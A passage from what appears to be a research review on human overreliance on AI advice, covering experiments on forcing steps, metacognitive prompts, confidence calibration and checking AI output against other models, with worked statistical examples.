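One alternative is an AI that responds to the person's reasoning. In an investment task described in *AI help me think but for myself*, participants used one AI that built on their own reasons for a decision and another that simply made recommendations. The first led to slightly better outcomes, while the second offered more new insights and required less effort. Building on people's reasons may also lead them to follow the AI when it is wrong. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, cite an experiment in which people who believed they had customised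 a recommendation system were more likely to follow it, whether or not it was right.

### The original experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 199 of them. For each of a series of pictured meals, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing both ingredients from lists of about ten.

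A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which contained few. Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note about its confidence. The three forcing designs required participants to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Each participant worked with two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

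The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Immediate AI answer | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Without AI, people correctly answered about half of the questions that the AI got wrong. When they saw the AI's suggestion immediately, they got almost none of these questions right, and the forcing steps reversed a little under half of that drop. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we have no reason from this experiment to prefer answering first to waiting. On the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, but this difference was not statistically significant.

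Forcing did not improve accuracy over all questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants who saw its answer immediately were right roughly 72% of the time, compared with 67% for those who faced a forcing step. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong but lowered it by about five points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise note that forcing reduced reliance on correct suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 75% of the time, well above either group.

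The experiment is also the usual source for the claim that people dislike forcing steps. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system, but neither of these two differences was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues rely more on the finding that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. This correlation could mean that effective designs are unpleasant, or that people who notice an AI's mistakes trust it less.

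The researchers then divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57% among those who scored high. Among those who scored low, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this result as a reason to consider need for cognition when adapting AI support to individuals.

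The evidence for such a gap is mixed. When the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient to remove more often, rising from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The groups differed more clearly in the complete decision, where accuracy rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Only the high group trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

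### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker and colleagues tested the answer-first version on 48 people with medical training: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but set its answers so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

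Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The others first listened, answered and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and could replay the sound before making a final decision.

Schlicker and colleagues expected the group that judged first to do better, but the two groups did about equally well overall. Average accuracy across both fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the group that judged first scored 52% and the other group 65%. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so final answers matched the AI's 48% of the time in the group that judged first and 35% in the other.

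Participants' unaided first answers did not become significantly less accurate during the experiment. From the second block onwards, they were more accurate than the final answers given with AI help, so participants were abandoning right answers for wrong ones. Physicians working with the AI failed one of the two standards of success in every block. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block and worse than unaided physicians in the other three.

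Few participants realised that the AI had deteriorated. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%), three from each group, mentioned it without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

Judging first should have made the decline easier to notice. Suppose a physician working alone is right on 80% of sounds and makes mistakes independently of the AI. If the physician's accuracy is *p* and the AI's is *q*, then

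share of disagreements = *q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*),

and the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement is *q*(1 − *p*) divided by that share.

| AI accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten sounds | Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

If the AI is as accurate as advertised, a physician who disagrees with it should usually defer to it. By the second block, deferring is usually a mistake, but the physician can learn this only from the growing number of disagreements. Two or four disagreements in ten cases could easily be chance, but eight should be hard to miss unless the physician takes each one as a sign of their own error.

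In Schlicker and colleagues' study, physicians became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no less accurate. The drop in confidence was clear by the third block, while the drop in trust in the AI became clear only in the fourth. The researchers think the advertised 96% may have led physicians to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI's.

They call this explanation tentative, and it depends more on when the changes happened than on how large they were. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell from 3.39 to 3.04 out of 5, and trust fell by about the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants rated their trust only after every fifth sound, so it is harder to tell when it declined.

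The trial gives more reason to doubt that judging first helps much than to conclude that it does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and scores in the last block varied so widely that the 12.5-point gap is less than two standard errors and, on its own, could be due to chance. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed, and the AI's complete failure coincided with the mismatched displays. The physicians also had no patient to examine and no other test results, either of which might have given them reason to overrule the AI.

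### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems that write documents often show a plan of the steps they propose to follow. Checking the plan could reveal a misunderstanding that is hard to spot in a polished draft, but people can accept a plan as uncritically as any other output. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan help.

The 214 participants each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay and a summary of a news article. Three of the plans contained an error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a forcing step if they were assigned one, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted feedback as overreliance if it accepted work that contained an error.

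There were four groups. The first answered an assumptions question by picking a step of the plan and identifying what the AI had assumed. The second answered a what-if question by choosing the most critical step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. The third answered both questions, and the control group just clicked to proceed.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective, but only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the comparison does not show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

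A further analysis, which adjusted for participants' traits and for the task, conflicts with the unadjusted averages in two ways. The group asked the assumptions question gave the most accurate feedback on average, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group. The adjusted analysis also found higher accuracy on the tasks with errors, while the averages showed lower accuracy on them. The two analyses cannot both be right as published. Both conflicts would disappear if the adjusted analysis had in fact predicted inaccurate feedback, in which case it would favour the assumptions question.

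Participants' opinions did not match the measured effects. They rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other version. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each question and the version with no question, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. One participant called the what-if question "more mental work than I expected".

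The interviews also suggest how a question about assumptions might work. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know where to begin checking. The question led them back to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that the task did not provide. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers' main difficulty was choosing what to check, and a well-aimed question could help with that. But Ghosh and colleagues put every error in the plan, which is what their questions were about. Such questions would be less useful for catching errors that the AI makes while carrying out a sound plan.

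### When a forcing step helps

Other recent results are also mixed. The review *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing steps made automation bias worse. But Ghosh and colleagues cite studies in which overreliance fell when people were given partial explanations, or explanations that contrast the AI's choice with a plausible alternative.

Forcing is most likely to help when the AI is often wrong and the reviewer can often do the task unaided. In the 2021 experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five where the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the gains and losses would balance when the AI was right about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost four points. It would then be worthwhile only if wrongly following the AI did more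 than five times as much harm as wrongly rejecting its answer. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages in a single task.

Reviewers also need a way to settle disagreements with the AI. The physicians had usable judgements, but their only information about the AI's reliability was out of date. Doctors could better decide when to keep their own answer if their hospital told them how accurate the AI has been on recent cases, or if they had further evidence about the patient. Without either, reviewers who answer first may simply abandon their answer when the AI disagrees.

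Answering first also takes more time, because people must judge every case twice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, such as when the AI is uncertain. This would also limit the loss on cases where the AI is right.

There is little evidence on what happens when people face a forcing step every day. The 2021 experiment took about 15 minutes and the one on writing plans about an hour. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested such steps within single sessions. Over months, reviewers might learn to enter a careless first answer just to see the AI's, or regular practice might preserve their ability to do the work unaided. Schlicker and colleagues think the latter benefit is possible even where accuracy does not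 improve.

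## Confidence in AI-assisted work, and prompts that aim to correct it

A first judgement is useful only if the reviewer trusts it to the right degree. The physicians who classified heart sounds lost confidence in answers that were no less accurate than before, while the programmers were confident in most of the solutions that still had a silent defect. Using AI can change people's confidence in an answer, in their own ability, and in the AI's reliability. These can change independently, so a prompt that corrects one may not affect the others.

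### Higher scores and higher estimates

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT-4o was open beside the questions, and participants had to send it at least one message per problem. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end, they estimated how many problems they had got right.

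The participants averaged 13.0, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had attempted the same problems without AI in an earlier study. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so the participants would have done slightly better by copying its answers. They believed they had scored 16.5.

The participants may have had no reason to judge themselves carefully, so in a second experiment Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurate estimates. They also recruited their own comparison group of 207 people who worked without ChatGPT, alongside 245 who worked with it.

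| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate | Mistakes made | Mistakes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 6.4 |

In the second experiment, which had its own comparison group, people with ChatGPT overestimated their scores on average by about as much as people without it. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5. The title of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore misleading, and Koch's description of the gap as wider with AI has weak support. The evidence for a wider gap comes from the first experiment, where a statistical model estimated about twice as much upward bias among ChatGPT users as in the earlier study, but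 the two samples were recruited years apart.

Overestimating performance by the same amount can still matter more when there are fewer mistakes to find. In the second experiment, people without AI expected 62% as many mistakes as they made, and people with AI expected 43%. Someone who expects three mistakes in 20 answers has less reason to recheck them than someone who expects six.

In the first experiment, participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described relying on it heavily without questioning its answers. The 31 people who described it as a partner, with phrases such as "we did this", scored 13.1 on average and thought they had scored 18.2. They overestimated by about five points, compared with about four among those who relied on it heavily, but the partner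 group was small and the researchers sorted people into these groups afterwards.

### A missing step

People answering multiple-choice problems can rarely use only part of an AI's answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, used a more open task, asking people to plan a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. GPT-4 had written advice for each event in advance, and the researchers had deleted important steps from it without telling the participants.

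In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice. They requested it for 81% of the events, and did so more often when they had little confidence in their own planning or high confidence in the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to receive advice on the second and third events or to plan everything alone.

| | Chose no advice | Chose advice | Assigned no advice | Assigned advice |
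|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a model plan's steps included | 27% | 55% | 44% | 56% |
| Deleted steps that people supplied themselves | 30% | 15% | 25% | 18% |

The advice made plans more complete but made people less likely to think of the steps it left out. Someone who judged the plans by their level of detail would prefer those written with AI and might never notice the missing steps. In the first experiment, people chose whether to ask for advice, so the drop could have reflected who asked. The second experiment assigned advice at random and shows that the advice itself caused a drop of about seven percentage points. The deleted steps were also hard to think of without help, since people working alone supplied only a quarter of them.

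People assigned to receive advice became more confident in the AI. Their average self-confidence after the task was the same as that of people who received no advice, although Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice raised it. With advice, people's self-confidence after the task followed their self-confidence before it less closely. A person who began one standard deviation above or below average ended 0.79 standard deviations from average on the same side without advice, and 0.68 with it. The advice thus slightly raised the self-confidence of people who began below average and slightly lowered that of people who began above it. This difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042).

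The effect also seems to have been limited to the events people received advice on. When everyone planned the fourth event alone, people who had received advice on the previous two were no more confident in themselves than the rest. Assigned advice did not change calibration either, since more confident people wrote more complete plans to about the same degree in both groups. In the first experiment, however, among people who had asked for advice, the more confident wrote slightly less complete plans. Because this reversal did not recur when advice was randomly assigned, it may reflect who asks for advice and how they use it.

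### Believing an answer and being able to prove it

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked people whether an answer was right, as most studies do, and also whether they could prove it. They surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints.

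On the hardest problem, 48% of answers were correct, but people's confidence that the solution was right was about 35 percentage points higher. Their confidence that they could prove it was about 14 points lower than their confidence that it was right. If these figures are reliable, some people accepted solutions they knew they could not verify.

These results are not very reliable. Hümmer and colleagues recruited volunteers at one institution, had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests. They also collected the ratings of belief and proof only from people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, but scored the answers of everyone who submitted one. Part of the 35-point gap may therefore come from comparing different people. The distinction between belief and proof is still useful at a checkpoint, because a reviewer can say "I think this is right" from a general impression but needs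 evidence to say "I can show that this is right".

### Why AI output can feel like understanding

The usual explanation is that people mistake reading an answer easily for understanding it. Someone who solves a problem unaided gets stuck, goes back and changes their mind, and learns from the difficulty which parts to doubt. An AI system supplies a finished answer within seconds. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally make people monitor their own thinking, especially in novices. Koch similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether one has understood an explanation or only read a fluent one.

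An AI's tone may itself affect people's confidence. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, summarised by Koch, people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed, and it stayed high after the AI was gone. People may also mistake information from a machine for their own knowledge. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which people who had searched the web came to overrate what they knew themselves.

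None of this explains why people without ChatGPT overestimated their scores on the law school problems just as much. People working alone have other reasons for overconfidence, and reading fluent output may replace those reasons rather than add to them. The overestimate would then stay the same size but be harder to correct, because the person has no memory of struggling with particular questions. Fernandes and colleagues did not test this in their experiments.

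It also matters whether people are confident in the AI or in themselves. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers described in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more self-confidence reported more. The survey relied on self-reports, but in the second planning experiment, too, self-confident people supplied more of the deleted steps, though confidence in the AI made no difference. A prompt that makes reviewers doubt everything might therefore reduce their trust in the AI, but it could also do harm by weakening the self-confidence that leads them to question its work.

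### What prompts are meant to change

A metacognitive prompt is a question or message meant to make users examine their own understanding, confidence or use of AI. Such prompts can have three effects, which are often conflated. The first is more reflection on what one is doing. The second is better behaviour, such as checking more, asking for different help or rejecting more errors. The third is better calibration, which means that people's confidence is closer to their accuracy.

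A prompt can change how people think, what they do or how well calibrated they are without changing all three. A reviewer may think hard about a question and then approve the same faulty draft. Another may check sources and catch more errors, yet remain equally sure of the drafts they judge correctly and the ones they misjudge. Calibration can also improve without any change in behaviour. If everyone in the law school experiments had subtracted four points from their estimate, the average overestimate would have almost disappeared, but they would have submitted the same answers.

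| Prompt | What the user sees | Judgement it should change | Effect in tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before use | A request to state goals and divide up the task | What the work needs to achieve | Better writing |
| Questions during use | Cues or questions while reading the AI's answer | Whether the reasoning holds up | Better judgement of logic in one experiment, no clear reduction in overreliance in another |
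| Questions after use | "Could you prove that this is correct?" | Whether there is evidence for the answer | Asked in surveys, not tested as a remedy |
| Critique beside the output | Possible weaknesses in the AI's work | Whether the output is good enough | Indirect evidence only |
| Confidence rating | A scale to fill in after each answer | How likely this answer is to be right | Ratings carry a little information; no evidence that giving them improves calibration |
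| Feedback on past accuracy | How often the user was right | How far to trust one's own answer | Evidence that better calibration improves reliance |
| Feedback on AI use | How much of the work the AI did | How much one has done or learned oneself | Better behaviour, no detectable change in calibration |

### Questions and critiques

The clearest support for asking questions before use comes from office work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports an experiment in which 297 knowledge workers each wrote two briefs with an AI system. For the first brief, one group used an interface that responded to their opening request with tailored controls, which had them specify their goals and break the task into parts before the system produced a draft. The prompts improved the writing, and people who had used them changed how they wrote instructions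 for the AI.

This is evidence of better work, but the improvement may not have come from better judgement of the AI's output. Clear goals give the AI more guidance, so the first draft may have contained fewer problems for the writer to find. To test for better judgement, researchers would need to give both groups the same flawed draft.

*Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025) tested prompts given during the search itself. Participants took notes while using Perplexity, an AI search tool, and the researchers sent them the prompts through a separate interface. The study aimed to increase critical thinking, which belongs under reflection rather than calibration, because a person can think critically about search results and still be too sure of the conclusion.

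Another experiment on questions during use, by Danry and colleagues (2023), did measure accuracy. It compared AI explanations phrased as questions with ordinary explanations that gave reasons, and people judged the logic of statements more accurately when the system asked them questions. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites this work in support of such prompts, but in the experiment on AI writing plans, neither of the two questions significantly reduced overreliance. One difference that might matter is that Danry and colleagues built their questions from the reasoning in the particular case, while the questions about plans left users to find the weak point themselves.

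Questions asked after people use AI can direct their attention to evidence. People can answer "Are you sure?" with a feeling, but "How would you show that this is right?" calls for a test, a source or a calculation. The second question could have prompted the programmers who ran generic checks to choose a specific one. This possibility still needs testing, because the surveys by Hümmer and colleagues used a version of the question only to measure confidence and cannot show whether asking it changes anything.

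A critique beside the AI's output suggests what may be wrong with it, such as an unsupported assumption or an alternative that the draft ignores. The argument for critiques is that people who assemble work from complete AI answers settle for whatever looks plausible. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* cites several papers that predict this will happen unless the system deliberately provokes self-criticism.

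The closest evidence is about AI explanations. According to Koch, Von Zahn and colleagues found that explanations can improve people's awareness of what they know, and their choices about what to delegate, when they make it easy to see how the person's reasoning differs from the AI's. People can make that comparison with a critique only if they have already done some reasoning. Otherwise, the critique is more fluent text to accept or ignore, and they may take a list of three minor objections as a sign that there are no major ones.

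### Confidence ratings

Rating their confidence in an answer might make a person notice a doubt, and an organisation might use the rating to decide which answers to check again.

The law school experiments give little reason to expect much from the first use. Participants rated every answer and still overestimated their scores by about 3.5 points, and by about 3.8 when Fernandes and colleagues promised money for accurate estimates. Maier and colleagues take this as evidence that paying people to judge themselves accurately does not work, but the evidence is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people to be paid and had no group that skipped the ratings. In Aalto University's press release, one of the researchers calls for platforms that encourage reflection, but the experiments did not include one.

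The second use depends on metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. In the first experiment, average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and for some of them it did worse.

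Suppose that confidence in right answers and in wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. With a value of 0.62 and 35% of answers wrong, as in this experiment, rechecking the less confident half of the answers would cover about 61% of the mistakes, compared with 50% for a random half. An organisation that reviewed only that less confident half would still miss about two mistakes in five.

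### Feedback on past accuracy

Confidence is hard to correct without information about results. Feedback on past accuracy, such as telling a reviewer that they were right on 70% of their last 50 cases, should help them decide when to keep their own answer and when to use the AI's.

Suppose half of a reviewer's cases are easy and half are hard. Working alone, the reviewer is right on 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, while the AI is right on 75% of each kind. The reviewer knows how accurate the AI is and always uses the answer they think more likely to be right.

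| How accurate the reviewer thinks they are | What they do | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on every case | Always keep their own answer | 70% |
| 70% on every case | Always use the AI's answer | 75% |
| 90% on easy cases, 50% on hard ones | Keep their own answer on easy cases, use the AI's on hard ones | 82.5% |

Telling an overconfident reviewer their overall accuracy moves them from the first row to the second. Their average confidence then matches their accuracy exactly, but they give up their own judgement even where it was better than the AI's. Most of the gain comes from separate feedback on easy and hard cases, which gives the reviewer's confidence some sensitivity.

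Earlier research supports the link between self-confidence and reliance. Koch cites *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which found that better-calibrated self-confidence led to more rational reliance and better joint results. He also cites He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), whose experiment with 249 people found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. Overconfidence in one's own ability can therefore cause underreliance on AI.

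This benefit shrinks as AI improves. If the AI in the example were right on 95% of both easy and hard cases, a perfectly calibrated reviewer would always use its answer. That would raise accuracy to 95%, but the reviewer would no longer catch any of the AI's errors. Calibrating people's confidence in themselves helps them find AI errors only if their own judgement is better than the AI's in some cases, or if their doubts lead them to look for more evidence.

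Feedback does not fully correct confidence either. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, immediate feedback reduced but did not eliminate the influence of the AI's expressed confidence on people's own confidence. The programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their results halfway through, but their confidence remained almost as uninformative as before.

### Feedback on how people use AI

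Maier and colleagues tested whether feedback about people's conduct, rather than their accuracy, could stop them from handing over to AI the work they were supposed to be practising. In August 2026, 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised fraction arithmetic on ten questions and then took a six-question test without AI.

One group practised without AI. The other four had an AI assistant that explained how to approach a question but gave the complete answer only if someone explicitly asked for it. All five groups saw the correct solution after every practice question.

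Two of the groups with an assistant also received a short message, written by an AI model, after each question. It had three parts:

- **How you used the assistant:** a description of what the person had asked for.
- **What that meant for your practice:** which parts of the method they had worked through themselves.
- **Something to notice:** a cue to monitor their own understanding, such as asking whether they could have named the first step.

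A bar below the message showed how much of the work the person had done and how much the assistant had done, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message did not tell people to ask for less help.

The researchers also tested a reward, alone and combined with the feedback. A correct answer normally earned ten points, but with the reward it earned five if the person had asked for an intermediate result and one if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

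| Group | People | Practice questions where they asked for the complete answer | Test score without AI | Questions by which they underestimated their test score | Sensitivity of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | n/a | 65% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
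| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Feedback cut the odds that people asked for the complete answer to a practice question by about half (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds that they answered a test question correctly by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. With feedback, the share of practice questions on which people asked for the complete answer was about five percentage points lower, and test scores were about five points higher, or about a third of a question on the six-question test.

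The evidence for both effects is moderate. The 95% confidence intervals for requests (0.22 to 1.00) and test scores (0.98 to 2.33) only just reach or include 1, which would mean no effect. Both results were significant because Maier and colleagues had committed in advance to one-sided tests, meaning they would test for an effect only in the predicted direction. A simpler analysis of each person's average supported the reduction in requests more clearly, but its interval for test scores still included zero.

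On the test, people who had received feedback scored about as well as people who had practised without AI, so feedback did not make the assistant a better way to learn than working alone. The group with AI alone did not score significantly worse than the group without it either, so there is little evidence of harm for feedback to correct. The advantage of feedback comes partly from the low scores of the group that had only the reward.

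The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. With or without it, almost four in ten people asked for at least one complete answer. But after doing so, people without feedback asked for another on the next question 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The reward was less useful because it reduced use of the assistant overall without significantly reducing requests for complete answers or raising test scores.

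The groups did not differ significantly on either measure of calibration. Before the test, participants predicted how many of the six questions they would get right, and every group underestimated its score by half a question to one question. The sensitivity of participants' confidence during the test was also similar across groups.

The content of the messages helps to explain this. Maier and colleagues had instructed the model that wrote them never to state whether an answer was correct, comment on a person's ability or predict how they would do later. People therefore learned from the messages how they had worked, but not whether their confidence was justified. People in every group had already learned from the solutions which questions they had got wrong. They were also not overconfident to begin with, so feedback meant to dispel a false sense of mastery had little to correct.

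The measures were also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Sensitivity cannot be calculated for someone who gets every question right or every question wrong, so the sensitivity analysis excluded 303 of the 704 participants. Among the rest, sensitivity was 0.05 higher with feedback than with AI alone, and the published averages and spreads are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.14.

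The underestimates in the fractions study also limit what the law school experiments can show about AI and confidence in general. The law school participants estimated a score they had already achieved with ChatGPT's help, without learning which answers were right. The people practising fractions predicted a future score without help, after seeing ten correct solutions. Either the kind of score or the exposure to correct answers could explain why the first group overestimated and the second underestimated.

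A comparable message at a checkpoint might tell a reviewer that they had approved the last ten drafts without opening a source. The fractions experiment gives some reason to think this would change what the reviewer does next, but not that it would help them catch errors. The researchers planted no mistakes for participants to find, and the assistant had given only correct numbers in their final checks before the study. To improve calibration as well, the message would probably have to include results, such as how many of those drafts later turned out to be wrong.

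## Checking AI output against sources, tests and other models

A reviewer needs evidence from outside a draft to find out that it is wrong. Triangulation means comparing an AI output with sources, tests or judgements that could err independently of it. For example, a lawyer can look up a cited case, a programmer can run code on a new input, and anyone can put the same question to a second model. These checks can expose errors that the reviewer and the AI share. But they work only to the extent that the outside evidence is wrong in different places from the output, so a second model will confirm any mistakes it shares with the first.

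Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 20% of the questions the first got wrong, so both are wrong on four questions and both are right on 64. They agree on 68 questions, and the agreed answer is wrong on four of these, or about 6%.

Models trained on similar text may instead fail on the same questions. If *p* is each model's error rate and φ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if the models are always wrong together), then

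share of questions where both are wrong = *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*),

and the share where both are right is (1 − *p*)² + φ*p*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Both right | Models agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | First model's errors that cause a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 64% | 68% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 69% | 78% | 11% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 74% | 87% | 16% | 32% |
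| 1 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, an answer they agree on still has a 16% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for the first model alone. The second model repeats two-thirds of the first model's errors, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal them. The models also agree more often than independent ones would, so a high rate of agreement may mean only that they are similar.

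When two equally accurate models disagree, one of them is wrong, but the reviewer can't tell which from the disagreement alone. The reviewer has to find out some other way.

Agreement between two models is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, provided that the models' errors are spread across the wrong ones. If each model is right 80% of the time on questions with four options, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, only about 2% of the answers they agree on would be wrong. The advantage shrinks if both models tend to choose the same wrong option.

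### Does agreement mean that an answer is right?

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement is a sign of correctness, mostly by looking at how often one model agrees with itself. In a graduate computing course, 53 people put difficult questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times each. The questions were four-option science questions from the GPQA Diamond test and competition mathematics problems. Ding compared the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was positive for every model and test but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

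Consistency was least useful as a sign of correctness for the largest model, GPT-4.1, on the science questions. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases. Its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases and 52% of all cases, so a reviewer who trusted only the consistent answers would have gained very little. A smaller model that reasoned step by step was wrong in 28% of its highly consistent cases and 42% of all cases. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far weaker than current models, so these error rates are out of date.

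Some of the consistency came from the order of the options rather than from the science. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although with so few questions the two estimates' margins of error overlap. The model chose the same content regardless of its position on only 35% of the questions. Reordering the options, or rewording a question that has none, is a quick check that removes one reason for a model to repeat a mistake.

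Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 of the science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions. The figures were 10 of 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.7. Chance would have produced matches about 27% to 38% of the time, given how often each model chose each letter. The excess over chance was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

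These numbers are small, and some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Ding notes that a few questions look ambiguous or mislabelled, and on one of them all four models chose the same option instead of the listed answer. Still, the comparison doesn't support assuming that models from different companies err independently.

Agreement is more useful for deciding where to focus effort. In a simulation on the same data, Ding stopped asking a model once its answers had converged, which required 60% fewer answers without changing the error rate. A reviewer could likewise start with the questions on which models disagree, as long as they also check some of the answers on which models agree.

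People can at least avoid making the models' answers more correlated. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (Marinov, 2026) proposes that researchers ask each model separately, without revealing their own view or the other models' answers, because a model's answer tends to shift toward a position stated in the prompt. The researcher treats both agreement and disagreement as hints about what to check, then uses an outside source to settle factual claims. Marinov illustrates this routine with cases from research practice but does not test it. The routine also cannot remove errors that come from shared training data.

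### A traffic light for physicians

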